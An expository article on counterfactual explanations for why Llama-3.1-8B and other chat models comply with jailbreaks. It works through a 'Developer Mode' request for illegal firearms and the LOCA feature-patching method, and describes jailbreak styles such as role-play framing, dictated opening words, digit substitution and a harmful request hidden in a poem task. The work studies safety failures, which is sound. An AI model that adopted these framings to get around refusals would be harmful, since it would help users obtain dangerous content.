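# When many equally minimal counterfactual explanations exist for a model's safety failure

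## What counterfactual explanations, jailbreaks and model features are

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision describes a change that would have led to a different decision. These explanations became popular for decisions about people, such as loans and job applications. Researchers now also apply them to language models, including to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Here, the explanation lists a few quantities inside the model that would have produced a refusal if they had been set differently.

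Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, studied one such prompt, which asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, how to acquire firearms illegally. The model complied. Their search method, LOCA, restored the refusal with two changes in layer 11, a middle layer. It strengthened a feature (an internal direction whose activity researchers interpret as a concept) that responds to harmful requests and weakened one that responds to harmless requests for computer code. In layer 3, LOCA needed five changes, which look quite different from those in layer 11. Most weakened features tied to harmless or generic text, many at punctuation marks. The last strengthened a feature that responds to harmless questions, which is the opposite of what one would expect, and Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they misinterpreted the feature.

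Both lists correctly describe what would have made the model refuse, but it is unclear which of them explains the failure. The layer-11 list suggests a simple explanation, that the jailbreak weakened a harm signal and made the request resemble a coding task. The layer-3 list supports a vaguer explanation. Layer 3 feeds into layer 11, so the two lists may describe one process at two stages, but they may also describe separate routes to a refusal, and the case study doesn't establish which.

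### The nearest input with a different output

The standard definition comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their example is an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. In general form, the explanation says that a model returned score $p$ because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned $p'$ had those variables taken other values while everything else stayed constant. Ideally the values change as little as possible, which gives what philosophers call the closest possible world. For an input $x$, a model $f_w$ with fixed weights $w$ and a desired output $y'$, the search is

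$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f_w(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x').$$

The first term penalises a candidate $x'$ whose output misses the target. The second measures the candidate's distance $d$ from the real input. In practice, one keeps raising $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target, then chooses the remaining candidate with the smallest $d$.

A lot therefore hangs on $d$. Wachter and colleagues suggested adding up the changes after dividing each by the variable's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that variable usually varies:

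$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}.$$

This distance tends to leave most variables unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. To show the effect of a poor choice of distance, they trained a small network to predict law students' first-year results from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, then looked for changes to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, plain squared distance gave an impossible grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. For the same student and network, the rescaled distance kept the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

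Even when the distance formula is fixed, two answers can tie. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes a lender whose model adds an applicant's salary to five times the bank balance and approves the loan if the total reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000. Raising the salary to $100,000 would get the loan approved, and so would raising the balance to $30,000. Suppose the median absolute deviation is $25,000 for salaries and $5,000 for balances. Each answer is then one unit away, as is any blend of them, such as $12,500 more salary with $2,500 more in the bank. A computer minimizing this distance will report whichever answer it reaches first.

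Wachter and colleagues already noted that several counterfactuals are possible. They ran their searches from different random starting points and suggested offering the different results as a set. Huang and Grote (2026) discuss the lack of a unique explanation as the "Rashomon problem" in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*.

### Recourse is advice

Someone refused a loan may care less about why they were rejected than about how to get the loan in future. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) separates these two questions. The second is about recourse, meaning the changes a person can make to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one.

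Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, built tools that search only over changes a person could make and list the alternatives. One hypothetical applicant could win approval by cutting their credit cards from five to three, reducing a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings and a retirement account. Ustun and colleagues state explicitly that such actions do not reflect the main reasons for the decision.

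Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, conclude that recourse is a recommendation problem and should not count as explanation at all. They argue that "If you were younger, the loan would have been approved" may explain a decision well, but nobody can act on it. Conversely, if the decision depended mainly on age, telling the applicant to pay off some debt may work, but it hides the main reason for the refusal. The survey by Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues is less strict and treats recourse as needing both an explanation and a recommendation, but on either view a statement can do one job well and the other badly.

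Advice also requires facts that an explanation doesn't. In the lender example, suppose that people looking for a home save 30% of their salary. A raise of $10,000 then adds $3,000 in savings, and the applicant reaches the threshold at a salary of $85,000. The counterfactual explanation gave $100,000 because it held the bank balance fixed. Finding the lower figure requires knowing how salary affects savings, and the lender's model doesn't contain that information.

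### Refusal and jailbreaks

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it to give helpful answers and refuse harmful requests. The same computation produces both answers and refusals, without a separate list of forbidden topics, and rewording a request can change which one the model gives. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in role-play, disguise its wording or spread it over several turns, and some are found by automated search.

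Much of the earlier research looked for a single explanation for all jailbreaks, for instance that they weaken a model's internal signal of harmfulness. Kumar and Ahuja object that different jailbreaks may work by strengthening or suppressing different concepts, and that one strategy may work for some kinds of request and fail for others. They therefore explain one prompt at a time, as a lender would explain the refusal of a single loan.

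### Layers, directions and features

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two steps (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). An attention step brings in information from the current and earlier token positions, and then a feedforward step, the MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

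An activation here is the vector at a particular layer and token position, so two changes at the same layer can affect different activations. In the firearms case, the first layer-11 change was at a marker that the chat format adds after the user's text, and the second was at a punctuation mark within that text.

Researchers commonly assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the concept is present to the extent that the activation points that way. Single neurons are poor candidates for such directions, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns better candidates from a large number of recorded activations. For an activation $h$ it computes

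$$z=\phi(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+b_d.$$

The first equation is the encoder. Each row of $W_e$ measures how well $h$ matches one feature, the offset $b_e$ shifts the threshold, and the function $\phi$ typically sets weak matches to zero. The resulting list $z$ usually has far more entries than $h$, with only a few of them active at once. The second equation is the decoder. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction that belongs to one feature, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to their activity to rebuild the activation as $\hat h$. Training minimises

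$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\,\Omega(z),$$

where the first part charges for errors in the rebuilt activation, the second charges for feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the one in Wachter's formula.)

That objective doesn't refer to meaning, so people label the features afterwards, usually by reading the texts on which a feature is most active. "A feature that responds to harmful requests" is one such label. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats any such label as a hypothesis that still needs testing on new examples.

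A transcoder has the same two-part form as an autoencoder, but it takes the input of an MLP and is trained to reproduce the MLP's output. Its training error is $\|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2$, again with a penalty for activity. An autoencoder describes a state of the model, whereas a transcoder approximates a step in its computation. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 features of each kind from a small model, without knowing which were which, and found an interpretable pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features. The choice between the tools is partly practical. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) points out that researchers can train an autoencoder directly on the residual stream, but a transcoder needs a particular component to imitate.

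### Patching, steering and ablation

To find out whether a feature matters, researchers change it while the model runs and watch the output. For a single direction $v$ of length one, the edit has the form

$$h'=h+\delta v,$$

and the three common techniques differ in where $\delta$ comes from.

Activation patching overwrites part of the model's state on the target prompt with activations recorded on a reference prompt. Patching along a single direction $v$ changes the target activation $h$ by $\delta=(h_{\text{ref}}-h)\cdot v$ in that direction, where $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference activation. For a jailbreak, the natural reference is the plain version of the same request, which the model refuses. The experimenter can also patch the whole vector, but then it is harder to tell which concept made the difference.

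In steering, the experimenter picks $\delta$ and often applies it at many or all token positions. Too small a value changes nothing, and too large a value can make the model produce nonsense. Ablation sets the component to zero or some neutral value to see what depends on it.

Kumar and Ahuja preferred patching because its values come from a real run of the model and because they could aim it at single tokens. That is a fair reason, but it does not remove the worry entirely. Patching combines one component from the refused prompt with everything else from the jailbreak, and perhaps no actual prompt would produce that combination. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that ablation can make a component look dispensable even though the model uses it, because redundant pathways can compensate. The techniques also test different things. A patch that restores refusal shows that the change was enough on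 that prompt, but not whether the model's ordinary refusals depend on the feature.

### How far the parallel with loans holds

If $x$ in Wachter's formula stands for the activations at one layer, $f$ for the rest of the model, $y'$ for a refusal and $d$ for the number of patches, the formula roughly describes what Kumar and Ahuja were searching for. Income and bank balance correspond to features, and the approved loan corresponds to the refusal. Ties are possible here too, because the formula doesn't depend on what the variables stand for.

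Research on counterfactual explanations has a concern similar to the one about unnatural activations. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) lists plausibility, meaning closeness to real data, among the properties researchers want in a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues had already observed that the tiny image changes that fool classifiers are counterfactuals under another name, and that they seem to work by moving images outside the space of real images.

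The two cases differ in other respects. Wachter and colleagues designed their explanations to show how a decision depends on external facts, such as an income that the applicant can check against a payslip, without describing the inside of the model. A feature can't be checked against an external record in this way, because it exists only relative to an autoencoder or transcoder that somebody trained, and its name is somebody's interpretation. However, knock-on effects are easier to handle inside a model. Running the model shows how a patch in layer 3 changes layer 11, whereas working out how a raise affects savings requires a causal account of the world.

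The largest difference is who can use the explanation. An applicant can earn more or pay down a debt, but the person who typed the jailbreak cannot change a feature in layer 11 and does not want a refusal anyway. Only the developer, or anyone running a copy of an open model like Llama, can act on a feature. A tie between explanations also matters more to the developer. An applicant with two equally short routes to approval can pick the more convenient one and forget the other, because only one decision is at stake. The developer has to stop the next jailbreak as well, and a change that would have restored refusal on one prompt may not work on another.

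## How a minimal explanation of one jailbreak is found

LOCA starts with two versions of the same request, an original that the model refuses and a jailbreak that it answers. Each step copies the value of one feature at one token from the run on the original into the run on the jailbreak, and LOCA repeats this until the model refuses the jailbreak too. The list of copied values is the explanation.

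The search covers one layer at a time. Kumar and Ahuja had autoencoders for seven of Llama's layers, so a single jailbreak can have seven such lists even when the method stays the same.

### Lining up two prompts of different lengths

Patching is simplest when two prompts differ by a single word, because each token in one prompt then clearly matches a token in the other. A jailbreak may add hundreds of tokens around a one-line request, and most of them have no match in the original prompt.

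Kumar and Ahuja divide each chat prompt into three parts. The system tokens come first and are the same in both prompts. In these models, an activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so the system tokens' activations are also identical and there is nothing to patch. The markers that the chat format adds after the user's text are the same in both prompts too, but their activations differ because different text precedes them. LOCA pairs these markers one to one.

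For the user's own text, LOCA repeats the original's activations to match the length of the jailbreak, or skips some if the original is longer. If the original had 10 tokens and the jailbreak 600, each original token would supply the reference values for 60 jailbreak tokens in a row. Kumar and Ahuja concede that this scheme is arbitrary.

### Measuring the distance to a refusal

The best test of a patch would be to generate the whole answer and read it, but doing that for every candidate would cost far too much. LOCA looks only at the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer. Write $p_o$ for these probabilities on the original prompt and $\tilde p_j$ for those on the patched jailbreak. LOCA tries to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them,

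$$KL(p_o\,\|\,\tilde p_j)=\sum_t p_o(t)\,\log\frac{p_o(t)}{\tilde p_j(t)},$$

where $t$ runs over all possible tokens. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. It grows when the patched jailbreak gives little probability to tokens that are likely on the original.

Suppose an answer can open with either "I" (as in "I cannot help") or "Sure". On the original, "I" has a probability of 0.95 and "Sure" 0.05. On the jailbreak, these probabilities are reversed. The divergence, using natural logarithms, is then 2.65. Patches that raised "I" to 0.5 would reduce it to 0.49. The figure of 0.95 is realistic. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building dialogue agents, reports it as the average probability of "I" when Llama 3 8B receives a harmful request.

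### Scoring every token and feature

Each candidate patch combines a token with a feature. The feature numbers in the firearms case go above 125,000, and the jailbreak had about 670 tokens, which makes roughly 80 million possible patches at one layer. Nobody can run the model 80 million times per step, so LOCA estimates the effects from a gradient, which measures how the divergence responds to a tiny change in each activation. The score for token $i$ and feature direction $v$ is

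$$d(i,v)=\Big[\nabla_{h_{j,i}}KL(p_o\,\|\,p_j)^{\top}v\Big]\;\Big(h_{o,M(i)}-h_{j,i}\Big)^{\top}v .$$

Here $h_{j,i}$ is the jailbreak's activation at token $i$, and $h_{o,M(i)}$ is the original's activation at the matching token. The term in square brackets is the rate at which the divergence changes as the activation moves along $v$. The other factor is the distance the patch would move the activation. Their product is the predicted change in divergence, so the best candidate has the most negative score.

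With invented numbers, three candidates might look like this:

| Candidate patch | Slope | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a "harmful request" feature at a closing marker | −0.8 | +1.5 | −1.2 |
| Weaken a "computer code" feature at a full stop | +0.5 | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| Strengthen a "violence" feature at a noun | −3.0 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

LOCA would choose the "harmful request" patch. The divergence is most sensitive to the "violence" feature, but the two prompts hardly differ on it, so copying its value over would barely change the divergence. The score for the "harmful request" patch predicts a drop in divergence from 2.65 to 1.45. The actual drop may differ, because the estimate assumes the slope stays constant over the whole distance.

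### Patching, then scoring again

LOCA then applies the selected patch, which replaces the jailbreak's component along $v$ with the original's, and runs the rest of the model. If LOCA picks a second feature at a token it has already patched, setting one feature could disturb the other, because feature directions can overlap. LOCA therefore replaces the vector $v$ with a set of perpendicular directions that together span all the features chosen at that token.

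After each patch, LOCA recomputes the divergence and all the scores, which matters because patches interact. In the example above, strengthening the "harmful request" feature might produce most of the effect that the "computer code" patch would have had. The score of the "computer code" patch could then shrink from −0.7 to −0.1, and another candidate would overtake it. A ranking made once at the start would still put the "computer code" patch second.

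The loop runs until the model refuses or the number of patches reaches a limit, which was 20 in the experiments. LOCA adds the best next patch each time and never removes an earlier one, so the final list may not be the shortest possible.

### Results on four models

The jailbreaks came from a collection that Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) built for *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, for a total of 10,800 attempts (presumably including the plain requests). Some attacks dictate the opening words of the answer, and others replace letters with digits. The automated grader HarmBench then classified each answer by whether it fulfilled the request.

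Kirch and colleagues also found a reason to explain jailbreaks one at a time. They trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a jailbreak would succeed. On Llama-3.1-8B, the classifiers were right more than 80% of the time for kinds of attack seen in training. When tested on a kind left out of training, average accuracy across the models was typically below 70%, and many classifiers did worse than chance.

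Kumar and Ahuja ran LOCA on four open chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 27B. When it patched early layers, LOCA needed an average of 6 to 8 patches to restore refusal on Llama and 12 to 16 on Gemma 2. In a sample of 50 prompt pairs, LOCA turned all the jailbreaks into refusals at layer 7 of Llama and layer 17 of Gemma 2. An explanation took about seven seconds to compute.

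These interventions are small. Earlier work restored refusals by steering every token of the prompt, which could mean 50 to 200 tokens. A list of six single-token patches is short enough for a person to read through and debate.

Later layers needed fewer patches, but they aren't necessarily better places to look for an explanation, because the model has already done more of its computation by then. Close to the output, one patch might be enough simply because it sets a feature that means "refuse". The explanation would then be circular, since it wouldn't identify what brings the model to the point of refusing. Longer lists of patches from earlier layers have a better chance of including that cause.

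The layer also affects where LOCA intervenes. In layer 3 of Llama, it mostly chose tokens from the user's text. By layer 15, its choices had shifted towards the closing markers, and almost all were punctuation, which Kumar and Ahuja define to include those markers.

### Why two earlier methods mostly failed

Kumar and Ahuja compared LOCA with two methods other researchers had designed for related purposes. They adapted both to the new task, but neither usually restored refusal, even with 20 patches.

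*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) describes one method for finding what activates a chat model's "refusal direction". Earlier work found that chat models have this direction in their middle layers. Adding it to the activations makes the model refuse, and erasing it stops the model from refusing. Lee and colleagues measured the direction in layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, computed the gradient back to layer 5, and looked for the layer-5 features that aligned best with that gradient, summed over all the prompt tokens. They tested a feature by adding it at every prompt token, usually at the highest strength recorded for that feature.

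They tried this on three harmless requests that the model normally answers. The results bear on whether explanations are unique, because different features could make the model refuse the same request. When a prompt asked for a strategy for hugging a person, adding any one of the features for sexual content, sexual violence or domination made the model refuse. When another asked how to get a client to pay for a service, features for scams, for hiding things and for fakes each produced a refusal. The wording of the refusal usually fitted the feature; with the "scam" feature, for example, the model declined to help with scamming people.

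So on each of these prompts, at least three different one-feature changes would have led to a refusal. These changes may not reflect separate mechanisms, because the features have related meanings and all act through the same refusal direction. The prompts were also easy to switch to refusal. In the discussion below *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, one of its authors called the prompts "very cherry-picked" and doubted that the method finds readable features for prompts far from the border between compliance and refusal. Successful jailbreaks of plainly harmful requests may well be far from that border.

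The other method comes from *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, in which Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) set out to identify the features that cause a model to refuse. In each layer of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they took the ten features closest to the refusal direction. They estimated how much each one affected the first token of the answer, averaged the estimates over the prompt, and kept the top 20 features across all layers. To test whether these features drive refusal, they reversed the features' activity, and the models then often answered harmful requests.

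Yeo and colleagues used a first-token measure but called it "merely a proxy loss", since a refusal extends over many tokens. They also restricted the search to features near the refusal direction because an unrestricted search often picked irrelevant features.

To adapt the two methods, Kumar and Ahuja kept each method's gradient, which is averaged or summed over tokens, and multiplied it by how far a patch would move the activation at a given token. They then took the 20 best pairs of token and feature all at once. They describe the adapted Yeo method without mentioning the restriction to features near the refusal direction. If they dropped it, they tested a weaker version of the method, because Yeo and colleagues had found that an unrestricted search performed much worse.

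In an ablation study, Kumar and Ahuja compared LOCA with two variants. One averages the gradient over tokens, and the other keeps separate gradients but ranks all the candidates only once. The full method beat both on Gemma 2, so keeping the gradients separate and re-ranking the candidates both help.

A feature may matter at only one full stop in a 600-token prompt, and averaging over the prompt then almost erases it. Lee and colleagues had already identified this as a weakness of their own method. If 20 candidates all do the same job, a single ranking may also select all 20, although the first few would have been enough and the remaining patches should have been used elsewhere.

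Both baseline methods were designed to find features that work across a whole prompt, and they may do that well, but they are poor at finding the few places where a small change is enough. Their failure is therefore only weak evidence that their features don't matter for refusal.

### The "Developer Mode" jailbreak at two layers

The firearms jailbreak told Llama to operate in a privileged "Developer Mode". Kirch and colleagues found that one Developer Mode prompt succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 40% of the time, more than any other attack they tested. The median attack succeeded 4% of the time. The table shows, in order, every patch that Kumar and Ahuja report for the firearms case. The change is how much each patch raised or lowered the feature.

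| Layer | Token | What the feature seems to respond to | Change | Divergence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Marker naming the assistant as next speaker | Harmful requests | +1.50 | 0.77 |
| 11 | Closing bracket and full stop in the user's text | Requests to generate code | −1.48 | 0.04 |
| 3 | "fabric", from "fabricating" | Generic text, with no clear pattern | −0.79 | 4.03 |
| 3 | Marker naming the assistant as next speaker | Newsletters, cookies, logins | −0.39 | 2.71 |
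| 3 | Closing bracket and full stop in the user's text | Full stops in text on chemical companies | −0.87 | 0.99 |
| 3 | An earlier full stop | Full stops in text on chemical companies | −1.20 | 0.77 |
| 3 | Marker ending the user's turn | Harmless chat questions | +0.70 | 0.40 |

The labels of both layer-11 features fit a simple account in which the harm signal was weakened and the request resembled a coding task. Kumar and Ahuja attribute the resemblance to the instruction to work in "Developer Mode".

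The interpretation of the layer 3 patch is more speculative. The patch falls on the token "fabricating", which is part of the jailbreak's instruction to make up an answer whenever the model lacked knowledge. An answer to the request would have to include website addresses for buying illegal firearms, and Kumar and Ahuja take the patch as evidence that the model treated inventing these addresses as harmless. However, the feature itself has no clear pattern, so this interpretation relies almost entirely on the token's place in the prompt. They interpret the next three patches together as signs that the jailbreak had strengthened harmless associations at important punctuation marks and closing markers.

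The fifth and last patch is hard to interpret because it strengthens the feature that Kumar and Ahuja suspect they misread. The model was still complying before this patch, with the divergence at 0.77, so the patch can't be dismissed as noise. By LOCA's criterion, the first four patches don't count as an explanation without it.

Despite their different labels, the two lists share two positions, the marker that names the assistant and the closing bracket with its full stop. At those positions, layers 3 and 11 could show earlier and later stages of one process. The other three patches in layer 3 have no counterpart in layer 11. One could test whether the lists are connected by applying the layer-3 patches and checking whether the two layer-11 features move in the expected directions. Kumar and Ahuja don't report such a test.

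The lists also differ in how well they recover the original behaviour. The two patches at layer 11 almost restore the original first-token probabilities, leaving a divergence of 0.04, while the five at layer 3 leave a divergence of 0.40. Both lists count as successes because LOCA's test requires only that the model refuse. A stricter test would have made the layer-3 list longer, so the number of patches in an explanation depends partly on how strict a test the researcher chooses.

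### Random matching works as well

The choice of token-matching scheme mattered little. Kumar and Ahuja repeated the main experiment on Llama with two alternatives, one that paired each token in the jailbreak's text with the original token whose activation was most similar, and one that paired them at random. Both kept the closing markers with their proper partners. Random matching did about as well as the other schemes.

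Kumar and Ahuja call this counterintuitive and say it needs more investigation. They hypothesize that most tokens in the original request have activations within the same "safety" subspace, a small set of directions that carry information about harm. Any of these tokens could then supply what the jailbreak lacks. This fits Lee and colleagues' remark that attention spreads the refusal signal across token positions, although they were describing the middle layers and the matching test also covers earlier ones.

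The closing markers may also explain part of the result, because they are matched correctly under every scheme and receive many of the patches by the middle layers. Random matching would harm the results most in early layers, where LOCA mainly patches the user's text.

If the hypothesis is right, and a random partner does just as well as the plain request, then a patch at "fabricating" adds a general sign of harm at a place where the model is sensitive to it. The patch then doesn't show that the model would have come closer to refusing if it had processed that word the way it processed the corresponding part of the plain request, because there is no corresponding part. The explanation no longer includes the details of the original prompt.

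Changing the partner changes the reference value, which changes the scores and can change which features LOCA selects. Kumar and Ahuja compare how well each scheme restores refusal, but they don't report whether the schemes select the same features. If the selections match, the explanations are more robust than the arbitrary matching suggests. If they differ, a single jailbreak at a single layer has several explanations of similar length, and which one the researcher sees depends on an arbitrary setting.

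### What the first token misses

On ordinary prompts, the first token of a model's answer is a useful sign of whether a refusal will follow. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tracked the probability of a token that typically opens a refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. This probability was clearly higher for open-ended questions that the models tended to refuse than for questions they never refused. These questions were not jailbreaks, though, and the writer of a jailbreak can dictate how the answer begins.

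Kumar and Ahuja describe two such failures. In one, a Developer Mode prompt led the model to open with "I cannot fulfill your request" and then add a second answer that complied. In the other, the prompt asked for a sonnet, a piece of prose and a limerick, with the harmful request hidden in the prose. It told the model to start with the heading "I. Sonnet", so the answer began with a Roman numeral that looks the same as the "I" of a refusal. In both cases, the model's responses to the original and the jailbreak began with the same token. The divergence was therefore tiny from the start, which left LOCA almost nothing to reduce, and a test based on the first token would count the jailbreak as a refusal before any patch. Most kinds of attack in the collection don't have this problem, but those that do tend to have it often.

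Kumar and Ahuja also generated full answers for 50 jailbreaks on Llama and graded them with HarmBench. LOCA left fewer successful jailbreaks than either baseline at every layer. This check confirms that LOCA outperforms the baselines, but because they applied all 20 patches first, it doesn't show that the short list of six or two patches produces a refusal that lasts beyond the first word. They also noticed that HarmBench sometimes grades a successful jailbreak as harmless.

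The first token would be a worse guide for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled two such models' responses to harmful requests. The vast majority began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. LOCA would need a different objective for these models, perhaps one based on the start of the final answer.

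### Early layers are harder to score and to read

LOCA's scores estimate how much each patch will change the divergence. Kumar and Ahuja compared these estimates with the actual changes for 28,000 patches on Llama, 20 for each of 200 jailbreaks at each of seven layers. The correlation was 0.81, which is high enough to guide a search. The errors were largest at layer 3, which has the most computation between the patch and the output, and they fell quickly by layer 7. A bad estimate can't produce a false success, because LOCA runs the model after every patch, but it can lead LOCA to choose weak patches, which remain in the explanation.

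Kumar and Ahuja found early layers slow to interpret and easy to misinterpret. They had less trouble with Llama than with Gemma, and they credit Llama's autoencoder, whose training data included chats. The choice of autoencoder therefore affects how easy an explanation is to understand.

A feature's label also doesn't necessarily describe what a patch does. The label comes from texts on which the encoder gives the feature a high value, but LOCA moves the model's activation along the feature's decoder direction. LOCA's formula doesn't depend on whether the feature is active on either prompt, so a patch can shift the model along a direction labelled "newsletters" even when the newsletter feature is inactive on both. This might be why some of the layer-3 labels seem to have so little to do with firearms, but Kumar and Ahuja don't report the encoder values needed to check.

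## What "equally minimal" means and how many explanations can tie

LOCA's explanations are short lists of changes, and Kumar and Ahuja call them minimal. "Minimal" can mean that nothing on a list can be left out, that no other list is shorter, or that the changes are as small as possible in total. Whether an explanation is unique depends on which meaning applies, and an example small enough to check by hand shows why.

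### Seven explanations for one refusal

Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal refusal score reaches 10. A jailbreak has brought the score down to 0, and five feature changes could raise it again:

| Change | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the score | +6 | +5 | +4 | +4 | +3 |

A set of changes is sufficient if their effects add up to at least 10. A sufficient set is subset-minimal if dropping any of its changes makes it insufficient, and minimum-size if no sufficient set has fewer changes.

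No single change reaches 10, but three pairs do: A and B (11), A and C (10), and A and D (10). These tie for minimum size. Four sets of three are also subset-minimal: BCD (13), BCE (12), BDE (12) and CDE (11). Every other sufficient set contains one of these seven.

No change appears in all seven. A, which has the largest effect, and E, which has the smallest, each appear in only three. Either AC or BDE would restore the refusal, but the two sets have no change in common. If each were published as the explanation of this jailbreak, readers would get two unrelated accounts of what went wrong.

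One could break some ties by accepting only explanations of minimum size. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, study a logical version of counterfactual explanation with this requirement. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations*, decided against it because nobody can say precisely whether one change, such as a higher salary, takes more effort than two, such as a better degree and a better credit score. They therefore report every subset-minimal set. The same doubt applies to features, since one large change to a feature that rarely varies may be a bigger departure than two small changes to features that vary often.

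A researcher may also accept explanations that are minimal within a tolerance. If one extra change is acceptable, all ten possible sets of three qualify along with the three pairs, for a total of 13 explanations. A tolerance on the score matters just as much. With the same five features, six pairs would tie if the model refused at 9, while AB would be the only minimum-size explanation if it refused at 11.

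### What a greedy search returns

A greedy search makes the change that helps most, then the next best, and stops when the model refuses. Here it picks A, then B, and returns AB. That is a minimum-size set, but the search doesn't show that AC and AD would have done equally well, or that four explanations don't include A.

Greedy search always finds a minimum-size set when the effects add up like this and the search has their exact values, because the two largest effects total at least as much as any other two. It may not when changes interact. Suppose A overlaps with the other changes, so that each of them adds 2 points less once A is in place, and that B and C add an extra point when combined. The search still starts with A (6) and then B (9), which is not enough, so it adds C and reaches 12. But B and C alone now total 10, which is enough. Because the search never checks whether A is still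 needed, it returns ABC, which is neither subset-minimal nor minimum-size.

Pruning solves only part of this problem, because it removes unneeded changes but its result can still depend on the order in which it tries them. Wang and colleagues use a pruning procedure called Shrink, which goes through a sufficient set and drops each change whose removal leaves the set sufficient. Applied to ABC, it drops A and keeps BC. In the original example, if Shrink starts with all five changes and tries them in alphabetical order, it drops A, because the others total 16, and then B, because C, D and E total 11. It can't drop any more, so it returns CDE. In reverse order, it drops E, D and C and returns AB. Both results are subset-minimal, but only AB is minimum-size.

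Even subset-minimality is guaranteed only if the test for success is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a successful set never makes it fail. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove this for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a behaviour, in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They also give a toy network where monotonicity fails. One component computes the right answer, and two others cancel each other out. Removing any one of the three spoils the output, so a search that tries single removals keeps all three, even though removing the cancelling pair together would leave only the component that computes the answer. Wang and colleagues assume monotonicity for their medical data, reasoning that bringing an abnormal test result into the normal range should never make a patient look sicker. Nobody has a comparable reason to assume it for patches inside a language model.

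LOCA is a greedy search without pruning, so it guarantees neither kind of minimality. Rescoring after each patch doesn't show whether an earlier patch has become redundant. In the firearms case, the first patch at layer 11 was not enough alone, so one more run with only the second patch would show whether the pair is subset-minimal. The five patches at layer 3 have 30 smaller combinations. LOCA already tried four of these, and testing the other 26 would take only seconds.

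Minimum size is much harder to establish. Showing that no single patch at layer 11 would have restored the refusal would require ruling out all of the roughly 80 million candidates, and LOCA ran the model on only one of them. The length of a LOCA list is therefore only an upper limit on the size of the smallest explanation.

### How the measure decides uniqueness

So far each change has been all or nothing. If changes can vary in size, three measures are common. For changes $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$, they are

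$$\#\{i:\delta_i\neq 0\},\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

"Minimal" can refer to the number of changes, the total change (L1) or the Euclidean distance (L2). These measures give different results in a smaller version of the example. Three features raise the refusal score by 2, 2 and 1 points per unit of change. Each change can be anything from 0 to 1, and the score starts 2 points short of a refusal.

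| Measure to minimize | Best changes to the three features | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Total change (L1) | The same two and every blend, such as (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Infinitely many |
| Euclidean distance (L2) | (0.44, 0.44, 0.22) | 1 |

The Euclidean answer divides the work in proportion to each feature's effect:

$$\delta=\frac{2}{2^2+2^2+1^2}\,(2,2,1)=\left(\tfrac49,\tfrac49,\tfrac29\right).$$

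Under the Euclidean measure, the shortest change that restores the refusal has length 0.67, compared with 1 for either single change. When effects add up, this change is unique. If two changes tied for shortest, the point halfway between them would also restore the refusal and would be closer to the start than either. In a real network, the halfway point may not restore the refusal, so ties can occur again.

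The unique answer changes every feature, so it is useless as a short explanation. In the firearms case, the list would be too long for anyone to read. We also can't learn anything about the model from this kind of uniqueness, because the same three features with the same effects yield one answer, two or infinitely many, depending on the formula the researcher picked.

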